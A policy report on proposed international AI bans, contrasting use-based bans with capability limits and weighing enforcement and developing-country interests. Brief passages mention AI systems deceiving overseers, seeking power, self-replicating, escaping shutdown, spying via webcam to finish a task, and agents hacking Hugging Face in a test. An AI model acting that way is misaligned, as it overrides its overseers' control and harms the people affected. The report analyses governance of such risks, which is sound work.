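# Bans on AI uses, limits on AI capability, and which of them developing countries support

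## Bans on uses, limits on capability, and which countries count as developing

Proposals for international bans on artificial intelligence (AI) come in two main kinds. Some would forbid certain uses of AI, such as killing people without human control, launching nuclear weapons, watching whole populations or passing software off as a person. Others would forbid building AI with certain capabilities, such as a system that can copy itself from computer to computer, or a superintelligence, which would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Developing countries hold about two-thirds of the seats at the United Nations, where campaigners hope to win such agreements. Few of these countries build advanced AI, many want more access to it, and some already live with harms from systems that foreign companies supply. The evidence on which kind of ban they favour comes from treaty texts,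 votes, speeches, national laws and opinion polls, and it is easy to misread unless the terms are clearly defined.

### What counts as a breach

A use-based prohibition forbids people or states from using AI for a stated purpose, however capable the system is. A user breaks it by using a system for that purpose. A capability-based prohibition forbids building or releasing a system that can do a stated thing or that passes a stated threshold, whatever anyone uses it for, so a developer can break it before the system has any users.

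Both rules still apply to people, since a court cannot fine a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts bans by target: what a system can do, what someone uses it for, or what harm results, regardless of design or intent. Sorting them into uses and system behaviours would have put almost every ban in the same category, because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of legal persons. Enforcement depends on the target. A capability ban implies evaluation before release, a use ban implies policing of conduct, and a ban on outcomes implies incident reports and liability.

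People in the field disagree about whether rules on uses are enough. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, holds that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, counters that developers can judge what a model can do better than the firms and people further down the chain. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and the material can then appear wherever the model is used. Police who enforce only the rule on use have to find each offender separately, and the model often comes from a company in another country. But a model's abilities are usually dual use, so limiting them also affects people who want them for harmless purposes.

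### Behaviours, the category in between

Campaigns tend to speak of red lines, meaning prohibitions that their supporters intend to hold without exception. A red line can apply to a use, a behaviour or a capability. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil-society campaign that started at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, sorts its examples into uses and behaviours. A red line on behaviour forbids a system from ever doing a stated thing, even when someone tells it to. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell, Edson Prestes and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that spies on someone through a webcam to help it finish a legitimate task. Because the user asked for nothing improper, a rule on uses might leave nobody to punish.

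In practice, such a rule puts a duty on the developer before release, although it looks like a ban on an act by the system. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by supporters of the campaign on the OECD's AI policy site, says that developers should demonstrate with high confidence, before release, that a system will stay inside the line, and redesign it if they cannot. It also says that the makers of current large language models "probably" cannot demonstrate this. Nobody can reliably trace why such a model produces a given output. Even if somebody could, the analysis would probably show that the model will cross the line, because it learned by imitating people, and people do many of the things the rules forbid. Testing a sample of prompts is not enough either, because users deliberately search for prompts that get past the safeguards.

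How much this demands depends on the standard of proof. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), also puts the onus on developers, but it would accept rigorous empirical evaluations as well as quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. If good tests are enough, a behaviour rule works as a product-safety standard that a careful company can meet. But if the rule requires something close to proof, and the OECD post is right about current models, it keeps those models off the market and so limits capability.

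The campaign's own list mixes bans on uses with limits on capability. It explains behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which is a fair description of a capability. It places a ban on mass manipulation by AI under uses, but the ban applies only to systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts, so an inspector would have to measure the system and also catch somebody using it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which represents national parliaments, avoids the difficulty by describing the campaign as one against what an AI system may be "built or used to do".

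### Four examples

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Global Call's sample wording would prohibit the deployment and use of weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. Because the wording covers deployment, an armed force can break the rule before anyone dies. Inspecting the weapon would reveal little, since two units may fly the same drone with the same targeting software, and only the one whose operators have stopped approving each strike is in breach. The evidence is in orders, training manuals and engagement logs, which armies do not readily hand over. A behaviour rule might not cover the case at all. The one drafted by Russell, Prestes and colleagues forbids AI systems to physically harm humans on their own, but allows a possible exception for regulated military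 use under the laws of war.

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures and systems through which a state orders and carries out the use of nuclear weapons. The campaign would prohibit delegating launch authority, or critical decisions in that process, to an AI system. Although the rule is use-based, it binds few states, because only the nine that have nuclear weapons can break it. A government would break it as soon as it adopted a procedure that leaves the decision to software, which could be years before any crisis. An inspector would need to see the launch procedures and the software connections behind them, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. The inspector would learn almost nothing from testing the AI model, because an ordinary program could fill the forbidden role.

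A ban on undisclosed impersonation can be written as a rule on uses or a rule on system behaviour. A rule on uses forbids people to direct an AI system to pose as somebody, and companies to run a chatbot that customers take for a human. The fraudster or company breaks the rule when the conversation happens, and inspectors rely on complaints, call recordings and whether a notice was given. A rule on behaviour requires that the system never claim to be a person, whatever its instructions. The developer breaks it by releasing a model that will make the claim, and inspectors test the model in advance by trying to get it to do so. The two rules also cover different wrongs, since a bot that admits to being a machine when asked could still send out a cloned recording of a minister's voice. Undisclosed impersonation does not take an advanced model, so either rule would reach companies in almost every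 country.

Of the four, self-replication is most clearly a rule about the system. The campaign's wording would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. "Significantly improving themselves" covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human work. A developer breaks the rule during development, as soon as a model acquires the ability, even if the model never uses it. An inspector would test in a sealed environment whether the model can obtain its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), get hold of another machine, install itself there and start running. The supporters writing for the OECD site consider this line easier to define than one against "power-seeking", because copying involves identifiable actions and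 outcomes, whereas collecting resources for a harmless task can look much like an attempt to gain influence. The World Economic Forum's narrower version prohibits systems from autonomously creating copies of themselves, so a model that could do so but never does would comply. Both are called bans on self-replication, but only the campaign's version limits capability.

### A model that can help design a pathogen

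A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons could be written as a rule on uses or a rule on capability, and the choice affects who can break it and what inspectors examine. A rule on uses would prohibit anyone from using AI to develop a biological weapon. A person would break it by setting out to make one with AI, and inspectors would look at laboratories, orders for materials and records of what the person asked the model. This rule would add little for states, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to develop such weapons by any means. A rule on capability would prohibit anyone from releasing a model that gives an untrained person substantial help towards making a dangerous pathogen. The developer would break it on release, and inspectors would run trials comparing how far people get with and without the model.

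That measurement is difficult. Russell, Prestes and colleagues single out advice on weapons of mass destruction as hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A hint that means nothing to a beginner could be the missing step for a trained virologist, and a vaccine researcher may need the same answer for a good reason. The OECD post takes a middle course by requiring that systems be designed to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. It bars detailed assistance to an "unauthorised user", which seems to leave the ability in the model for approved laboratories.

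The Global Call lists this item under behaviours, but its sample wording forbids deploying systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction. By the definitions above, that is a capability-based rule, because deploying such a system breaks it even if nobody misuses the system. A government that says AI must not be used to make biological weapons has agreed only to the use-based version, which does not limit which models a company may release.

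### Frontier AI, compute thresholds and the states that host developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set changes as new models come out. Schwab and colleagues treat it as a subset of general-purpose AI, the class of models that can perform many different tasks. Some general-purpose models, such as the free chatbots on many phones, are not near the frontier.

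Because capability is hard to measure, lawmakers often use a compute threshold instead, stated as the number of calculations used to train a model or the number of chips in one place. Calculations are counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, which is ten trillion trillion. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26, as did the reporting rule in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Crossing one of these thresholds brings a developer extra duties but is not banned, whereas a capability-based prohibition would use the same sort of number as a ceiling.

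An inspector can estimate whether a model crosses a training threshold from chips, electricity and time, without examining the model itself. But the threshold counts only training. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews proposals for governing models once they are running, finds that recent authors share the view that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability at that stage. A developer can get more out of a finished model, with no further training, by letting it work longer on each answer or connecting it to tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define thresholds in their own safety policies by what a model can do, and crossing one triggers stronger security and controls on release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that both company thresholds and compute thresholds prescribe what developers must do but leave largely open who else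 may obtain the capability. This objection bears on countries that import their AI.

Schwab and colleagues place the frontier developers mostly in the United States and China. They count a country as a host only if a developer headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model above the Californian threshold, according to published estimates up to 30 July 2026. France, home of Mistral AI, and Canada, home of Cohere, are their borderline cases, and both fall below it. The United Kingdom does not count as a host either, although Google DeepMind, which has an American parent, works from London. A capability-based ban set at that threshold would therefore stop work today almost only in the United States and China. For other governments it would mainly be a commitment about the future, and it would affect their citizens through which models they could buy. A limit on chips in one place could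 also affect a country that hosts large data centres for foreign firms. Most use-based rules, by contrast, apply immediately to any state with a police force, an army or a telephone network.

### Who counts as a developing country

In this report's counts, developing countries are the members of the Group of 77, a United Nations bloc that 77 developing countries founded in 1964. The group now says it has 134 members. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in January 2026 that it represents over 80 percent of the world's population (China Daily, 2026).

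The Group of 77 has described itself as 133 member states plus China. It issues statements as "the Group of 77 and China" because China supports the group but does not regard itself as a member. A total that includes China includes one of the two states with frontier developers. The list also includes the State of Palestine, a UN observer with no vote in the General Assembly, so the group and China together can cast at most 133 votes. Mexico left the group after joining the OECD in 1994. The group approved its return in 2023, but the official list does not yet show Mexico as a member.

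The label "developing" covers countries with very little in common. India has about 1.4 billion people and nuclear weapons. The United Arab Emirates is rich enough to build large data centres and train its own AI models. Kenya has the lowest score of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues rated on economic weight, defence, computing resources, diplomacy and similar measures. Kiribati, a chain of Pacific atolls with fewer than 200,000 people, was not rated. Each of the four has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Their governments do not always negotiate together. For climate talks, the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC) lists India in a bloc with Brazil, South Africa and China, and the Emirates in the Arab group.

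"Global South" would not solve this. Evani Radiya-Dixit and Angèle Christin interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners for Stanford HAI's *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025) and found that the term often implies that the countries are all alike, underdeveloped and technologically illiterate. They recommend naming specific regions and power structures, and note that many people find "developing countries" more offensive because it ranks nations. The one advantage of "developing countries" here is that the Group of 77 uses it for its own members and publishes a list of them, so anyone can check a count. Where the evidence is about particular countries, naming them is better than using either label.

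Governments' positions also need to be considered separately from public opinion. In July 2026, Uruguay's delegation delivered a statement for the Group of 77 (2026) at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It spoke for more than a hundred governments, but voters in countries such as Kenya and India had no direct say in the text. On some bans, governments and their citizens have opposed interests. A ban on mass surveillance restrains the interior ministry and protects the people it would watch, so a government's silence on the subject is weak evidence of what its citizens want.

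## What the proposed bans say and how each would be checked

To enforce a ban, a government has to know which act breaks it, where the limit is set, who checks compliance and what the penalty is. Only one of five international proposals made since 2024 specifies all four in detail.

The scientists of IDAIS wrote the oldest proposal, the Beijing statement, in March 2024. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single-sentence demand. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think that superintelligence built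 with present methods could kill everyone. Anthony Aguirre (2026), the Future of Life Institute's president, made the most recent proposal on 24 September 2026. His *Statement* called on every country to halt recursive self-improvement.

| Proposal | What breaks it | Threshold | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, IDAIS | A system that can copy or improve itself unaided, help design weapons of mass destruction, launch serious cyberattacks or deceive its overseers, or one that seeks power | No figures; registration above unspecified compute or capability levels | National regulators, with an international audit of their rules | Loss of access to global markets |
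| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Left to negotiators; ten examples | No figures | National authorities, and perhaps an international body | "Severe" national penalties, not specified |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, Future of Life Institute | Developing superintelligence | A description, with no test | Nobody | None |
| Draft agreement, Scher and colleagues | Training above a limit, keeping undeclared chips, doing prohibited research | 10^24 FLOP for a new model; clusters of more than 16 top-end chips | A technical body, US and Chinese inspectors, intelligence services | Loss of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, armed force |
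| Aguirre | Developing the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement | None | Presumably national licensing authorities | Exclusion from national markets; criminal liability for executives if a system causes significant harm |

The Beijing statement matters now mainly for its influence on later proposals. The Global Call credits Chinese and American scientists for its red line on self-replication, and the World Economic Forum article on red lines for AI behaviour also refers to the Beijing statement. Three of the statement's five red lines concern what a system can do. Under its enforcement plan, a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its regulations, and the country's own regulator would judge particular systems.

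The Beijing line on cyberattacks rules out AI systems that can, on their own, carry out attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. Whether those agents crossed the line depends on how large a loss counts as "serious", and the statement gives no figure and names no body to decide.

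The Statement on Superintelligence is vaguer still. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 71,000 people have signed. The short text can probably attract such a wide range of people because it settles so little. Nobody has the job of declaring a scientific consensus or measuring public support. Inspectors would also have nothing to look for until a developer had built superintelligence, and by then an inspection may be too late.

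Aguirre's demand sets the line earlier, at recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems might reach superintelligence. Fortune (2026) describes this as AI taking over meaningful parts of the work of designing and training its successors. An assembly of Nobel laureates drew a much narrower line in its Rome Declaration of July 2026, which opposes "fully-automated" self-improvement that people cannot monitor or halt, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. A company whose engineers approve each change that an AI system proposes might break a ban based on Fortune's description but comply with one based on the declaration. Aguirre does not choose between the two definitions. Staff of leading AI companies wrote in a letter, which Fortune reported in July, that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace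 progress at the frontier deliberately. If they are right, governments could adopt a halt today but would struggle to check it.

### The Global Call's ten examples

The Global Call's organisers give ten examples of possible red lines, six under uses and four under behaviours, without endorsing any in particular. The examples divide differently when sorted by what would count as a breach.

| Example | Campaign's heading | Kind of rule, judged by its wording |
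|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Use | Use |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Use | Use |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Use | Use |
| Children's safety | Use | Use, plus a duty to assess child-facing systems before release |
| Human impersonation | Use | Behaviour: forbids systems that hide from users that they are AI |
| Large-scale superhuman persuasion | Use | Capability and use together |
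| Malicious cyber use | Behaviour | Capability: forbids uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Capability |
| Autonomous self-replication | Behaviour | Capability |
| Termination principle | Behaviour | Capability: forbids developing systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control |

All four of the campaign's "behaviours" are limits on capability. The organisers seem to have noticed that their vocabulary lacked a term for this. The Future Society, one of the two groups that run the campaign, refers to unacceptable "applications, capabilities and behaviors" in its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

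The termination principle is the hardest to classify, and it may restrict more than its supporters intend. When a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can download copies, and nobody can switch them all off. Read strictly, the principle could stop developers from publishing the weights of any model that might escape control.

The Call's list does not include superintelligence. In an online discussion, a reader asked why, and whether the organisers had left it out to win signatures. The reply, which also appears among the comments of Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the campaign's two lead organisers, was that the campaign wants to stop the precursors of superintelligence, and that the line on self-improvement is meant to do this. The reader responded that AI companies already use AI to write code and evaluate models, so the line would have to target fully autonomous research,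 and that a person who rubber-stamps an AI system's decisions might not slow the process much.

The reply covers only one route to superintelligence. A company that got there through ever larger training runs, with people still doing the research, would not break the line on self-improvement, although it might break the termination principle. Segerie's broader defence is that the Call is "intentionally broad" and that exact wording has to come from negotiation. That is a reasonable way to gather signatures, but endorsing the Call does not commit a government to any particular limit on capability or use.

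### How a compute cap would work

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit training compute instead. Their draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller runs do not. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10^24 limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Existing models would stay legal but could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. The draft treats any unauthorised run that breaks these limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

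Enforcement starts with the chips, which the draft measures against Nvidia's H100. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at the standard precision for this purpose. Sixteen of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16 a second, so a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a week and one of 10^24 about two years. The draft assumes lower-precision arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and chips that are busy half the time, so the two adjustments cancel out. Because sixteen H100s are too slow to be much use for a forbidden run, the draft lets people keep that many without declaring them. Anyone with more has a "covered chip cluster" and must keep it in a declared facility.

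Governments would have 120 days to find every such cluster and register its location and the type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where they exist. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them.

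Finding the chips that already exist is harder. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect its buildings, transmission lines and heat. Intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. According to the paper, it is uncertain whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 would probably be difficult, so governments would rely on compulsory declarations, sales records and informers for those. Under the paper's timetable, governments would register the largest clusters on the first day and those of about 16 chips only in the second year, which does not fit the 120 days in the treaty text.

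Inside a declared facility, inspectors must distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so inspectors could allow only slow cables between chips. They could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work to check that it matches the declaration. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off. For a training run in the middle band, the developer hands over the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either country can refuse.

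A government that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The suspected country must then open the site within 24 hours, though it need not accept more than 20 such visits a year. But the treaty's Executive Council must first approve each visit by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The proposal's answer is that each would run its own intelligence effort alongside the common one, as the superpowers did under earlier arms treaties.

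The council could penalise a state by demanding that it give up hardware or by calling for sanctions. As a last resort, a party could sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that never joined or has withdrawn. States outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips, and members would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures that other members take to stop development in those states. Parts of the treaty's text come from arms agreements such as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

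### Whether a university or government cluster would count

Universities and ministries usually buy AI chips in servers of eight. Two such servers with H100s contain 16 chips, which the draft does not cover. Three servers in the same building, with 24 chips, are a covered cluster, and the draft gives this case as an example. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, three servers would cost roughly $750,000. They could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about five days, but would need sixteen months to reach 10^24.

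Older equipment can qualify because the draft also counts memory. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. The larger version of Nvidia's earlier A100 chip has the same 80 gigabytes as an H100 but about a third of the speed. Three servers of these A100s have less computing power than eight H100s but 1,920 gigabytes of memory, so a university running them would have to declare them. A government's supercomputer is covered whatever its age, because the list of examples includes "every supercomputer".

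After declaration, a university could still run existing models and train small ones, below 10^22 FLOP, without permission. To train anything larger, it would need consent from both Washington and Beijing. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology, subject to a veto by either. According to the paper, owners of smaller clusters may also have to move their chips into a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. A country without a suitable centre would have to build or adapt one. Inspectors might also require a centre they can reach within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

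The proposal defends the 16-chip line partly on the grounds that few individuals own that many chips. That is true, but a physics department or a weather service might. A country with no AI company could therefore have sites on the register, while its government would have no seat on the council that sets the limit unless the council expanded.

### Cheaper training and open weights

The main technical objection to such a cap is that a fixed number becomes less restrictive over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train when the treaty enters into force would take 10^22 a little over four years later. A group with 16 unregistered chips could then train it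 in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make the erosion worse. Several already exceed the cap, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and no treaty can recall the copies people have downloaded. The draft limits further training to 10^23 FLOP, which is meant to stop people from turning an old model into a much stronger one. But sixteen H100s, too few to have to be declared, can do that much computation in 73 days. Someone who starts from a published model therefore avoids most of the two-year delay that protects the main limit.

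One reply is to lower the limit as methods improve. Aguirre's earlier proposal, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would let an international agency do this to compensate for better algorithms. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits at once for thirty days, after which the council has to agree. It also provides for tests on models in the monitored band, so that officials can see how much capability a given amount of computation now produces. But if methods improve by a factor of three a year, the 16-chip line would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. Soon afterwards the limit would cover home computers. The MIRI authors doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

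They therefore propose to slow progress in the algorithms themselves. Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. It also bans funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited part of this research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The paper estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred people matter most. It also concedes that a small group with ordinary hardware could escape notice.

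The authors accept that the objection succeeds against a compute cap on its own. Whether it succeeds against their whole scheme depends on whether states can control research as well as hardware, and there is little evidence that they can. The authors cite American secrecy rules for nuclear research, but governments already controlled that field when the rules began, whereas millions of people already know about machine learning. In November 2025 the authors judged that the scheme would work if governments adopted it then, but warned that it might not if governments waited. On the estimate they use, the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three with each year of delay. A ban on research would also apply to a university with only two servers, whose staff could break it by publishing a paper.

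### Checking a ban on a use

A ban on mass surveillance can't be checked by counting equipment, the way a limit on chips can. Suppose a treaty adopted the Global Call's wording and a member country had several thousand street cameras with face-recognition software in its capital. The cameras would be little evidence of a violation, because police who obey the ban may search the same footage for a missing child. An investigator would have to establish how many people the network identifies, for what reason and on whose authority.

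A check could start with the purchase contract, which should show whether the police ordered live matching of every passer-by or a tool for searching recordings after a crime. It could then turn to the reference database. With a list of 500 wanted people, the software can recognise only those 500, but a link to the national identity register would let it name almost any adult in the street. The search logs record whom officers looked for and when. If officers looked up hundreds of people who had attended a demonstration, with no warrant and no crime under investigation, that would be strong evidence of a breach. Former operators and court files might fill in what the logs leave out.

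The government under suspicion holds most of this evidence and can withhold or delete it. The software supplier may have copies of the contract and sometimes of the logs, and a supplier based abroad might have to produce them for its own authorities. Even if every record were open, the parties could still disagree about what "mass" means. The campaign's wording gives no number, so a government with 200,000 people on its watch-list could claim that it targets only suspects.

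For weapons, the question is whether a person approved the particular attack. Examining the targeting software cannot answer that, but monitoring the control link may. If another state's receivers picked up no signal between a drone and its operators before the strike, and nobody had approved the target earlier, the drone probably selected it alone. An intact log would show how long passed between detection and firing, and who pressed what. It might also show that an operator confirmed dozens of targets in a minute. This would satisfy a rule that requires human approval, but few people would call it "meaningful human control", the phrase in the campaign's text.

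The campaign suggests that an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, should audit AI systems from any company or country. Auditors could check the four capability items on the list by testing systems, but to check the rules on surveillance, autonomous weapons or nuclear launch, they would need police and military files. The campaign does not explain how they would get those files. A government could easily sign a use ban without inspectors even if it intended to go on as before. Support for the MIRI draft would be stronger evidence that a government means to comply, because it would have to open its data centres from the first day.

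### The end-2026 deadline

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. But even if its own plan had fully succeeded, treaty talks would only have started by then, and enforcement would still have been years away. Under the plan, states could endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and the UN dialogue in Geneva in July could define a fuller set. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

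Progress has been slower than that plan. The campaign reports contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in its first six months, including one in Delhi during the summit. It does not report that the states meeting there endorsed red lines. In late September 2026 leaders were still issuing joint appeals, including a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Even on autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed for much longer than frontier AI, ministers at a forum in New York were asking for treaty negotiations to begin in November. An enforceable agreement by 31 December was by then very unlikely.

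## Why a country without frontier AI companies might prefer one kind

The usual account is that developing countries' interests favor bans on AI uses over limits on AI capability. Bans on uses address harms their citizens already suffer, and leave a country free to buy, adapt and build AI for everything else. Limits on capability guard against disasters that may never come, and would keep the strongest models in the hands of companies in two countries. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) said that while the West worried about extinction, governments elsewhere wanted to know how to get the technology. It was published during the September summit of BRICS, an eleven-member group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

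This account explains the appeal of access well but is weaker on what each kind of ban would cost a government, and when.

### Kicking away the ladder

The accusation that a limit on AI capability preserves inequality between countries comes from trade policy. In 1841 the German economist Friedrich List accused Britain of growing rich behind tariffs and then preaching free trade, which he compared to climbing a ladder and kicking it away. Ha-Joon Chang, a South Korean economist, revived the image in a 2002 book. Applied to AI, the accusation is that companies in rich countries trained their models without limits and would now forbid others to do the same.

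AI investment and infrastructure are unequally distributed. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, out of $344.7 billion worldwide. They count about 260 data centres in all of Africa and 4,438 in the United States. Danish (2026) warns in *AI and the Global South* that most developing countries could end up supplying data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere. That paper was written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, but it gives its author's opinion and does not commit the member states.

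The objection is strongest against a rule like MIRI's draft treaty, which would leave existing models legal. American companies that have already passed 10^26 FLOP could keep models trained with at least a hundred times the computation that the cap would allow a newcomer. The same cap would apply to everyone, but a company in São Paulo could not catch up by training with as much computation as the American companies did.

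One reply is that few countries had started building frontier AI anyway. In the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, David Grigorian notes that public debt leaves governments little room for costly AI industrial policy, although they can still adopt the technology. A cap would also stop the leaders from training larger models, and without one their lead may keep growing.

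People in the countries that lead in AI use a similar argument. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), another South Centre paper, quotes US Vice President JD Vance telling the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents". According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, some technology executives and investors now complain that safety warnings from the largest companies could lead to regulation that protects those companies from smaller rivals. These complaints are about competition between companies, and a cap could shield OpenAI from a start-up in California without changing anything for Kenya.

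### Who pays, and when

A cap on frontier training would require little of Kenya, which has no training run to cancel and no frontier developer to close, though a ministry might have to declare a few clusters of chips. A ban on live face recognition by police would require the police to switch off any live matching they use and somebody to check the search logs, and the government might have to write off contracts. Cai and Guan report that government agencies in many developing countries lack people who can evaluate models, draft procurement contracts or enforce rules. They also warn that countries that copy the European Union's rules may face compliance costs before they have built any capacity to innovate.

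The usual account is therefore wrong about which kind of restriction burdens governments more in the short term. It may still be right about citizens, who benefit from a ban that restricts the police.

Bans on uses also differ in how much they restrict a country. Forbidding AI to launch nuclear weapons would restrict Kenya as little as a training cap would, because Kenya has no nuclear weapons and no frontier AI companies. How much a rule restricts a government at first depends on whether that government already does what the rule forbids, and only loosely on whether the rule bans a use or limits a capability.

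### What a cap could cost later

A cap would take away future options that are worth far more to some countries than to others. Kiribati would lose almost nothing, but India could come up against a cap fairly soon. Gill and Dhar, in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, cite India's commitment to offer 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates. If all of them matched Nvidia's H100 and worked on a single job, they would reach MIRI's limit in under eight hours and California's frontier threshold in about a month. These times are a theoretical minimum, since a public pool serves many users at once. Danish cites an estimate that countries will put about $1.3 trillion by 2030 into "sovereign AI", meaning their own data centres, models and supply chains. A cap would reduce the value of any part of that investment meant for training large models.

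The length of the ban matters too. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that he wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development. A country that hopes to build frontier AI would give up less under a cap that ended once stated conditions were met.

More expensive or delayed access to models would affect many more countries. In 2024 the World Bank tested an AI tutor in an afternoon programme for secondary pupils in Nigeria's Edo State. *Zpomalit AI je neetické, ale závodit bez pravidel také*, a commentary in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports that pupils learned in six weeks what takes others a year and a half to two years, and argues from this that the poorest would bear much of the harm from a slowdown. But the tutor used the AI of 2024, and a cap on new training would leave models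 of that kind in use. Pupils would lose only what later models would have added, which the trial could not measure. Some useful tools don't need a large model. Danish gives the example of PlantVillage Nuru, an app that helps farmers identify pests and crop diseases offline.

Restrictions on chips could do more damage than the lack of a newer model. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, and Dhar, who runs a foundation, compare two engineers working on crop forecasts for West Africa. The one in London can test a change every thirty minutes, while the one in Lagos may wait days between runs. A rule that made chips scarcer in Lagos would slow her work further, whether or not frontier models improved.

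The later a cap on AI capability starts, the more ordinary computing it may have to cover. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, describes a regime that would let people run existing systems but would also have to cover small clusters if they could run a catastrophically dangerous model. If developers build such models before governments act, the rules will have to cover much less powerful equipment. A country that cares about cheap local computing therefore has a reason to prefer an early cap to a late one.

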